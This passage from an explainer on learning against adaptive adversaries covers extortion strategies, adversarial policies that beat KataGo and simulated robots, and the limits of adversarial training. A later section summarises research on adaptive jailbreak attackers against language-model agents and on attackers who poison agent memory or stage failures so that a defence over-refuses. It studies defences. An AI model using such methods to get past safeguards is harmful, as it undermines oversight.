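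The third column shows the extorter's chance of cooperating now minus what it did last round, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column averages zero too. The extorter's average gain is therefore three times the opponent's. The opponent's behaviour affects how often each row occurs, but it can't change this relationship.

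Suppose the opponent always cooperates, and the extorter cooperates in a fraction q of the rounds. The extorter averages 5 − 2q and the opponent 3q. The fixed relationship requires

(5 − 2q) − 1 = 3 × (3q − 1)

which gives q = 7/11. The opponent gets about 1.91 a round and the extorter about 3.73. If the opponent always defects, both soon get 1 a round. Press and Dyson therefore conclude that an opponent who merely adapts to improve its own payoff does best to give in.

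Defecting scores higher than cooperating in every round, whatever the extorter does, so a learner with low ordinary regret would not give in. Both sides would end up with 1. A learner that tried each action for long enough would find that cooperating gets it 1.91, and the extorter would then get 3.73. Learning the true consequences of its actions raises the learner's score, but also gives the extorter a reason to target it.

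### People who refuse

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested how people respond to such strategies. They had 60 students at two German universities each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, without telling them how long the game would last or what kind of opponent they faced. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they rewarded cooperation about as strongly but weren't designed to earn more than the student.

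| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. They still earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them in only 34% of rounds, compared with 68% for the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion didn't cooperate at all. When a student cooperated 10 percentage points less with the strong extorter, the program lost about 2.9 cents a round and the student lost about 1.1.

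Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment of unfair behaviour, and more than half the students said that equality had influenced their decisions. But a simple habit of copying the program's last move might explain much of it. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. The extortionate programs opened by defecting and never cooperated after mutual defection, while the generous ones opened by cooperating. A student who copied an extortionate program would have got stuck in mutual defection, even without realising that the terms were unfair.

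People also give in under some conditions. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned the game, they cooperated about equally with the extortionate and generous programs. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people saw no point in punishing a machine, or they had time to learn which choices earned them more.

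### Whether to give in

If a threat will continue whatever the learner does, the learner does better by yielding. It loses 0.2 a round instead of the 0.8 it would lose by refusing in the pay-or-refuse example, and it earns 1.91 instead of 1 against the extorter. People who would refuse anyway argue that the learner's policy affects whether anyone makes the threat at all.

Suppose it costs the adversary 0.1 to carry out a punishment, and the learner refuses with probability r. Then

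adversary's expected gain per round = 0.2 × (1 − r) − 0.1 × r

This is positive only when r is below two-thirds. If the adversary knows that the learner refuses more often than that, it does better by leaving the learner alone. The learner then loses nothing, which is better than losing 0.2.

A learner can resist extortion in the prisoner's dilemma in a similar way. Suppose it always cooperates after the other side has cooperated. After the other side has defected, it cooperates one time in eight if it had cooperated itself and one time in four if both had defected. By the same reasoning as in the extorter's table, this ensures that the learner falls short of 3 by twice as much as the other side does. Combining this with the extorter's own rule gives both payoffs:

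| Extortion factor | Extorter's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal shares) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

The more the extorter demands, the less it gets, so it should stop if it cares about its own payoff. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that have this effect "unbending". Yielding to an extorter with a factor of 3 would bring the learner 1.91 a round. Resisting brings about 0.51 less than that if the extorter persists, but 1.09 more if it switches to equal shares. Resisting is therefore worthwhile, on average, if the chance that the extorter will adapt is at least about one in three.

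An extorter's best protection is to be unable to adapt. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion works for players who stubbornly keep their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents. Each side benefits from convincing the other that its own policy is fixed. If both succeed, the adversary keeps punishing, the learner keeps refusing, and both lose. A policy of refusal also deters only adversaries who know about it.

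Refusing sometimes has lower policy regret than yielding. Suppose the adversary in the pay-or-refuse example gives up for good after 200 refusals in a row. Over 1,000 rounds, refusing then costs about 160, while paying costs 200. The learner that uses ten-round blocks would miss this, because it would see refusals costing 0.8 a round and go back to paying. It would have to refuse for more than 200 rounds to find out, and if the adversary needed 300 refusals, refusing would cost about 240, more than paying.

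Refusal can't deter an adversary that profits from the punishment itself. A cowbird that destroys a nest usually gets to lay in the replacement, so it might go on destroying nests even if no warbler ever gave in. Outside rewards can also sustain extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that human volunteers kept extorting their partners when whoever finished ahead received a bonus, although the partners could punish them by defecting. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that an imbalance of power can also help the extorter.

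When the adversary depends on the learner's compliance, punishment can benefit the adversary because the learner learns from it. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* models a population in which some hosts reject the first parasite egg and accept later ones only if the parasite has retaliated. Retaliating parasites are most common when there are many such hosts. As more hosts accept eggs without punishment, retaliation becomes unnecessary and gradually declines, and the mix of hosts and parasites keeps cycling. According to the Max Planck Society's *Fear of the cuckoo mafia*, retaliation works only if the hosts can learn and the parasites return to the same nests.

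Giving in may also attract other adversaries. If giving up 0.2 a round to one adversary brings four more with the same demand, the learner loses 1.0 a round, more than the 0.8 it would have lost by refusing the first one forever.

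## Does training against a known attack protect an agent from the next one?

An agent can learn to avoid attacks before it meets a real adversary. *Adversarial training* means training an agent on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. The agent loses to an attack many times in practice, where losing does no damage, and stops making the moves that lost. But an adversary that reacts will look for another attack, so the training is much more useful if it also helps against attacks the agent has never practised against.

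### Opponents that fall over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied simulated robots that other researchers had trained to compete in simple sports. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The robots had learned by *self-play*, practising against copies or earlier versions of the players in training. Because each robot kept facing opponents that were trying to win, one might expect them to be hard to beat.

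Gleave and colleagues froze the runner so that it no longer learned, then used reinforcement learning to train a new blocker against it. The blocker could observe what the runner did but had no access to its program. It trained for about eight hours on four processor cores, less than 3% as long as the runner had trained. An ordinary blocker won 47% of its games against this runner, and the new one won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. A policy that makes one particular opponent fail without playing well in general is called an *adversarial policy*.

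To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues blinded it to the blocker's movements by feeding it a fixed, typical position for the blocker. The blinded runner beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time, so the sight of the blocker must have been causing the falls. But it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, so odd behaviour alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner.

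How well the method worked depended on the opponent and on the robots' bodies. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of its three opponents fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary wrestlers did. It was also much less successful when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, perhaps because these have fewer joints for the adversary to pose.

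Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner in two ways. One version trained only against the contorted blocker, while the other faced either that blocker or an ordinary one, chosen at random for each game. Both versions cut the contorted blocker's wins to about 10%. But the first forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker, and the second lost to it about ten percentage points more often than before.

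Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers against the retrained runners, and the new blockers won at least as often as the contorted blocker had originally. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. This is substitution, like the hijackers' move to kidnapping. The new blockers also beat the original runner, so the retraining hadn't created the new weakness. The researchers still found the result somewhat encouraging, because the adversary now had to get in the runner's way physically and could no longer win just by confusing it.

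### A ring around a group

These robots weren't especially good at their sports, and a more capable agent might not have such weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of connected enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group in danger can sometimes escape by capturing some of the stones around it.

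KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who will win, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Their adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

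The first weakness the adversary found was trivial. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

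A new adversary trained against the patched program found the "cyclic" attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows how it works. The adversary places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones, which would normally be a good way to capture it. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

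The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by exploiting a weakness that some other programs share. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

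People had used KataGo as a training partner since 2019, apparently without noticing the weakness. Self-play may have hidden it, because a copy of KataGo has the same blind spot and so wouldn't deliberately build rings or be able to exploit them.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to counter the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from hand-written positions in which the attack was already under way. They later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits.

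Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still used the cyclic attack, in a slightly different form.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions of KataGo. Against the December 2023 version, they found a new variant of the cyclic attack and a different "gift" attack. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one in return. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the capture. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost then survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though it learned to play under the rule and its network receives a signal marking the moves it forbids.

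KataGo's developer later found that older versions misjudged such positions too. As with the runner, the newly found weakness existed before the training against the known attack, and that training didn't fix it.

In February 2024, the developers added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that built a larger, oblong ring and beat the May version most of the time.

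| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the training | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, before the training | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
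| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The last column includes all the computing used to produce each attacker, including the computing for earlier attackers it was developed from. These figures are Tseng and colleagues' estimates; Wang and colleagues had estimated the original attacker's share at 14%. The gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more, but 512 visits is still well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman.

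### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developers had added each new attack by hand after someone found it. Tseng and colleagues automated this for their second defence. They retrained the June 2022 version of KataGo until its results against the cyclic attacker stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the new KataGo, retrained KataGo against the new attacker, and so on for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength at ordinary Go.

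In each round, KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it was facing, soon winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds. In a test against all the attackers it had practised against, the final version would have lost only a few games in a hundred.

Tseng and colleagues instead tested the finished program against three attackers it had not faced in training. They made the first by continuing the ninth-round attacker's training against the finished program. They trained the other two without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. The "atari" attacker started from an early stage of the original attacker and leaves many of its own stones one move away from capture. The "stalling" attacker started from the finished version of the original attacker and passes for its first few moves.

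| Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of KataGo's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All three use variants of the cyclic attack. A person who knows how to beat one variant almost certainly knows how to beat them all, but KataGo seems to have learned something narrower that doesn't carry over well from one kind of ring to another.

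The small percentages in the last column understate how much computing the attacks took compared with the defence, because most of the defender's computing went into making KataGo good at Go in the first place. The atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor of a standard type). KataGo's retraining over the nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, or about 4,400 including the attackers it needed to practise against. The atari attacker therefore used about a third as much computing as the defence it broke.

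### A different kind of network

Tseng and colleagues' third defence used a vision transformer in place of KataGo's usual convolutional network. A convolutional network processes small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results layer by layer. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly, so it might not have this problem.

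Tseng and colleagues were the first to train a strong Go program of this kind by self-play. It reached about the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker had never played against it, but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After more training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

In total, the attacker used 467% as much computing as the program it beat, mostly because the new program had trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attacker's extra training alone used about 73% as much computing as that program. The result shows that the weakness doesn't depend on convolution, but it gives little indication of how much computing it would take to attack a transformer that had trained for as long as KataGo.

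A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, had blamed convolution but now conceded that he seemed to have been wrong, though he noted that the attack on the transformer did look different. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs against the cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust on cyclic positions but still vulnerable. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since practising against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves in the same way may make a program less likely to explore unusual positions.

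### What the defences achieved

The training was still useful. Each defence against a known attack worked, and it took less compute than finding the attack. KataGo's retraining took between 8 and 85 GPU-days a round, compared with 238 to 1,195 for the attacker's. The training also seems to have reduced the number of attacks that work. The new cyclic attacker from the December 2023 contest built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that other shapes had stopped working.

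Attacks that succeed at high search budgets also came to require more compute. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. Against the nine-round KataGo, the only attacker that did well at that budget took 7,337 GPU-days in total and won 59%. An adversary with limited resources might have given up before reaching that total.

But the nine-round defence made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the version from before the nine rounds beat the final version in 66% of games. The retrained runner had also become weaker against one kind of opponent as it became safer against another. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength because robustness was their priority, while KataGo's developers used far fewer attack positions.

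*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post on the attacks, raises two possibilities. KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could remove, or there might always be another exploit to find. The evidence so far fits neither very well. The attackers found only three broadly different kinds of attack (passing, rings and gifts), and a simple rule permanently stopped the passing attack. But a new form of the ring attack has appeared after every round of training. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Their collection grew slowly because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to withstand them.

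### KataGo since 2024

No published study seems to have trained a new attacker against a version of KataGo released after May 2024, so it is unknown how well current versions resist new attacks. A larger and stronger network came out that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because their software would have needed more work.

Two news stories from 2026 are relevant, but neither describes a test of this question. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. Before the match, he said that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). A player with a reliable cyclic attack wouldn't need a head start, so the handicap might suggest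 that the attack has become harder to carry out. But he might have ignored the attack because he wanted to play normal Go.

Ke Jie, a former world champion who once lost to the program AlphaGo, made the opposite claim in August. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a livestream in which he said people can now beat the best programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. He seems to have meant something like the cyclic attack, but the report doesn't specify any program's version or give results. He may have been repeating what others had achieved years earlier.

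### What a passed test is worth

Suppose an attack comes in 100 forms. After practising against nine of them, a learner can withstand those nine and 80 others. The adversary never wins in a test that replays the nine forms, and wins 11% of the time in a test that picks forms at random. But an adversary that keeps trying forms until it finds one of the remaining 11, then keeps using it, wins every game from then on. Replaying old attacks tests only the cases the learner has practised, so it misses the worst case, which is the one this adversary exploits.

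At 4,096 visits, the May 2024 version of KataGo lost 3% of games to the cyclic attacker from the previous contest, but 75% to the attacker that had trained against this version.

A learner's *exploitability* is how much an opponent that best responds to its policy can gain against it. For a learner with policy π,

exploitability = max_σ u(σ, π) − v

where u(σ, π) is the adversary's average result when it uses policy σ, and v is what the adversary would get if both sides played perfectly. In Go, if the players swap colours and there are no draws, v is a win rate of 50%. The original attacker's 97% therefore means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. It could have been higher, because some other attacker might have won every game.

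A single attacker's win rate gives only a lower limit on the win rate of the best possible attacker. A 3% win rate isn't a useful limit, since the best possible attacker can always get at least 50%. Playing more games against the same attacker doesn't help. If it wins none of 50 games, a tester can be 95% confident that its true win rate is below about 6%, but that result doesn't limit how often other attackers could win.

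Training a fresh attacker against the finished learner is a much better test, because it searches for the worst case. If the attacker succeeds, the learner is clearly not robust. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that fits its attacks to the defence under test, treats a single success as enough to show what a realistic attacker can achieve. A failed search is harder to interpret, because the learner may be robust, or the tester may have looked in the wrong place or stopped too soon.

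Some of the nine rounds made KataGo look safer than it was. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against it at 16 visits or more, and a tester who stopped after one of those rounds might have concluded that the training had worked. But the ninth-round attacker later beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, even at high search budgets. The earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining a weak idea. Similarly, the atari attacker stalled at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, although the ninth-round attacker shows that a much better attack was possible.

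It is also hard to tell from an attacker's progress whether it is about to succeed. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high search budgets. The seekers in the hide-and-seek game took similarly long to get past the locked ramps. Progress also depends on the attacker's starting point. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues started from a copy of KataGo, which already plays Go superbly, made no progress in 50 million training steps.

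It would therefore be more honest for testers to report how hard they looked for attacks. Tseng and colleagues define *training-compute robustness* as the smallest amount of computing that produces an attacker with a given win rate. A successful attack puts an upper limit on this amount, but a failed attack doesn't establish a minimum, because another method may succeed with less computing. For a win rate of 50%, the amount can't exceed the computing used to train the learner, since repeating that training produces an equal opponent.

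They also propose two other standards. A program is *human-robust* if it never makes a losing mistake that an ordinarily skilled person would reliably avoid. None of the defended versions of KataGo meets this standard, because an amateur could save the rings they lose. The other standard measures how quickly a program overcomes an attack as its thinking time increases. By this measure, the nine-round KataGo did well against the atari attacker but poorly against the ninth-round attacker.

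### Defences that keep learning

Other kinds of AI have gone through the same cycle. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes how adversarial training stopped one early type of attack on neural networks. Researchers then developed multi-step attacks, another defence countered those, and further attacks broke that defence. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that most language model defences with reported failure rates near zero failed against attacks tailored to them.

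In most of these cases, the defender stops learning before the adversary does. Gleave and colleagues note that testing a model and then freezing it is standard practice in safety-critical systems, so that further training can't introduce new faults. But freezing the model also gives the adversary a fixed target. *AutoDojo* notes that a detector of malicious text could be retrained on the benchmark's attacks, but the benchmark would then be run again against the retrained detector.

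Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while adversaries are still trying to learn an exploit. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) try this in *Self-Evolving Defense* with AI agents, language models that use tools such as email or a code editor. Their system, SED, keeps a growing library of written rules and adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions, without changing the model.

After each task, SED prompts the same language model, in a separate request, to judge whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes one or more rules that describe what went wrong, what to look for and how to respond. It merges each new rule with a similar one, or files it under a more general rule that might also cover variants. Before the next task, it selects up to three rules that best match the request, along with the general rules above them. This is close to the simplest form of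 learned avoidance, since the system learns only from harm.

Le and colleagues first show that a fixed test can be misleading. The filter Llama Guard 3 reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests against one model from 25.9% to 2.8%. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that adapts to the defence, the rate fell only from 98.0% to 97.9%. They then tested SED and four other defences against AutoDAN-Turbo and a second adaptive attacker, X-Teaming.

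| Model | Attacker | Success with no defence | Success against the best other defence | Success against SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
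| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

SED did best in every row, though its lead was small in half of them. Its largest gains were on the model that was easiest to attack. SED also usually did best on fixed tests with that model, but other defences beat it on some benchmarks.

Le and colleagues also measured how well the agent did harmless tasks, because a defence that refused everything would block every attack but be useless. With SED, DeepSeek's score on one set of harmless tasks fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and on another it stayed at 89.7%. The learned rules don't seem to have made the agent much too cautious.

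These are the developers' own results, and the attackers had a fixed number of tries for each harmful goal. The KataGo contests suggest that a more persistent attacker, or one designed with SED in mind, could do better. SED usually can't write a rule against an attack until that attack has succeeded, which is too late if the adversary needs to succeed only once, for example to steal a password. In the tests, SED started each benchmark with an empty library, though Le and colleagues say it could ship with rules from earlier attacks. The judge is the same model as the agent, so it may miss harm that the agent failed to recognise, and SED would then learn nothing.

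Attackers can also manipulate a defence that keeps learning. Le and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can plant false experiences in the memory of agents like these and influence them in later sessions. An adversary might stage failures so that SED writes overly broad rules and the agent refuses legitimate work. A frozen model avoids this risk, but it can't learn from attacks.

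## Which ways of learning hold up better, and at what cost?

Freezing a learner and letting it keep learning both carry risks. Several methods reduce one risk without bringing back all of the other, but each has a drawback.

### Tossing a coin

Route A costs the traveller 1, route B costs 3, and running into the ambush adds 10. Suppose the traveller takes A with probability p. The expected cost is then

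ambush on A: 11p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 8p

ambush on B: 1p + 13(1 − p) = 13 − 12p

The first cost rises with p and the second falls, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. At p = 1/2, both are 7. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the traveller's *minimax strategy*, the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost across everything the opponent could do. The traveller can't guarantee a lower cost, because an ambusher who waits on A 60% of the time makes both routes cost 7.

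| Traveller | Ambusher always on A | Ambusher who predicts the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 11 | 11 |
| Learns to avoid A for good | 3 | 13 |
| Switches after every ambush | 3 | 12 |
| Tosses a coin | 7 | 7 |

Subtracting 7 from the last column gives each traveller's exploitability, which is 6 for the one who always avoids A and 0 for the one who uses the coin. Compared with avoiding A, using the coin loses 4 more per trip if the ambusher never moves, and 6 less if the ambusher follows the traveller to B. The coin is better on average when the chance that the ambusher reacts is above 40%.

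The choice of road has to be truly random. A traveller who tries to look random by never taking the same road three times in a row is predictable after two consecutive trips on one road, because an attacker knows the next trip will be on a different one.

The two-route game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In such games, a pair of minimax strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. *BL-WoLF*, a paper on learning in zero-sum games, concludes that a player facing a knowledgeable opponent plays well only by using a minimax strategy.

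### Friend or foe

Randomising is wasteful when nobody is trying to cause harm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a test in which the best behaviour depends on whether rewards are placed at random, to help the agent or to thwart it. The agent starts in one of three rooms, each with two boxes, only one of which contains a reward. In the white room, chance decides which. In the green room, a "friend" predicts the agent's next choice from its past choices and puts the reward there. In the red room, a "foe" makes the same prediction and puts the reward in the box the agent seems least likely to choose.

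In the green room, the agent should pick either box and stick with it, so that the friend can predict its choice. In the white room, it should learn which box pays more often. In the red room, it should choose at random. An agent that tossed a coin in every room would miss half the rewards in the green room, while one that always picked the same box would soon get nothing in the red room.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learning algorithms for a million steps in each room. Both did well with the friend. Against the foe, one of them, Rainbow, had trouble because it nearly always takes the action it estimates to be best. It found a makeshift solution, which was to walk into a wall and keep pushing until one of the random moves it makes to explore during training sent it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first but became a poor strategy as the share of random moves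 fell from 100% to 1% over the course of training. The other, A2C, learns a probability for each action, so it could learn to randomise. It did almost as well as possible in all three rooms.

The agents had an easier task than a real learner would, because they trained in each room separately and never had to work out whether they faced a friend or a foe. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst quarter of the 20 training runs, which makes both algorithms look more reliable than they were.

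A learner can do better than a coin flip in the red room because the adversary follows a fixed rule. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) used a version of the room in which the adversary estimates how often the agent chooses each box, giving more weight to recent choices, and puts the reward in the box with the lower estimate. An agent that kept the same estimate could find the reward every time. Their learner predicts the adversary's next action and chooses its own accordingly. They report that it reaches optimal results, while ordinary Q-learning does not.

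This requires the learner to think one step further than its adversary. Gallego and colleagues also found that, in the game of chicken, a learner that predicted its opponent from the frequencies of past moves lost to a more sophisticated learning algorithm, but one that also modelled how the opponent was predicting *it* scored higher than the opponent. The opponent could add another step too, though, and a learner that guesses wrong about how far its opponent thinks may become predictable again. Using the coin wins less in the red room but doesn't depend on such a guess.

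### A cap on steering

To calculate a minimax strategy, a learner must know its loss from every possible outcome. A learner without this knowledge can still limit what an adversary gains by steering it. If the learner keeps its swap regret low, the adversary can get no more than about its Stackelberg value.

The usual way to get low swap regret is to run a separate copy of an ordinary no-regret algorithm for each action. The copy for Right learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner plays Right, and checks whether another action would have done better in them. In the Top-then-Bottom game, Mid would have done better than Right in every such round. Mid's losses during the Top rounds would have counted mostly in the copy for Left, so the copy for Right would soon have shifted to Mid.

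Learning is slower because a learner with ten actions needs ten copies, and each gets only a share of the experience. The cap also doesn't help against retaliation, which the learner has to handle by holding each action for longer.

### Risking what the opponent gave away

A minimax player doesn't take advantage of a weak opponent. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, study players that try to do so in repeated zero-sum games while keeping the minimax guarantee. These players depart from the minimax strategy only when they risk no more than the opponent's mistakes have already given them.

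Suppose the ambusher sometimes oversleeps, so that there is no ambush on either road. A traveller who tosses a coin then expects to lose 2 instead of 7, and is 5 ahead. On the next trip, the traveller can take A without tossing the coin. The loss is at most 11, which is 4 above the usual 7, and the 5 covers it. The expected total for the two trips is therefore at most 13, compared with the 14 that the coin alone guarantees. If the ambusher has overslept again, the traveller loses 1 less by taking A than the coin's expected loss. Taking B outright could mean a loss of 13, which is 6 above the usual, so it would take two such mornings to cover the risk.

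The traveller has to count what the ambusher's mistake was worth on average, ignoring luck. If he took A while the ambusher waited on B, he lost only 1, but the coin could equally have sent him into the ambush. The ambusher had made no mistake, and a traveller who took extra risks because of such luck could lose more than 7 a trip on average.

In this game, a strictly safe traveller would keep tossing the coin forever against an ambusher who always waits on A, and would never reduce his loss to 3. The coin gives the traveller a loss of 7 wherever the ambusher waits, so always waiting on A is not a mistake against it. To do better than 7, the traveller has to accept a worse worst case.

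| Chance of taking B | Cost if the ambusher stays on A | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 7.00 | 7 |
| 7/12 | 6.33 | 8 |
| 3/4 | 5.00 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 13 |

For each unit the traveller hopes to save, his worst-case loss rises by 1.5 units. If he accepts a rise of at most 1 unit, he can take B slightly more often than A, whatever he believes about the ambusher.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, apply such a budget to small games, including a simplified form of poker called Leduc hold'em. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when the evidence puts it clearly outside the normal range, and it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then computes a response to an imaginary opponent who has these weaknesses part of the time and is otherwise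 free to counter the program's play. Before using this response, the program calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it. If that exceeds the budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the program tries a more cautious response.

Li and Huang tested this against 24 scripted opponents, with ten matches of 800 hands against each.

| Strategy | Average gain per hand late in the match | Most a perfect opponent could win per hand |
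|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Equilibrium half the time, best response to the estimated opponent otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Best response with full knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The program gained about a fifth as much as a player who knew the opponent perfectly, but it risked only about a fortieth as much. The mixture in the third row gained slightly more than the program, but its exposure was nearly 14 times as large. A best response to an inaccurate picture of the opponent can be an extreme strategy, and a player who uses it half the time is still exposed half the time.

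The program also faced an opponent that played badly on purpose, as a mongoose feints at a cobra, then switched to the best response once the program had changed its play to take advantage. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget. A wrong estimate of the opponent could reduce the program's winnings, but it couldn't push the expected loss beyond the budget, because the check doesn't use the estimate. The guarantee covers only expected losses, so a run of bad cards can still push the actual loss past the budget.

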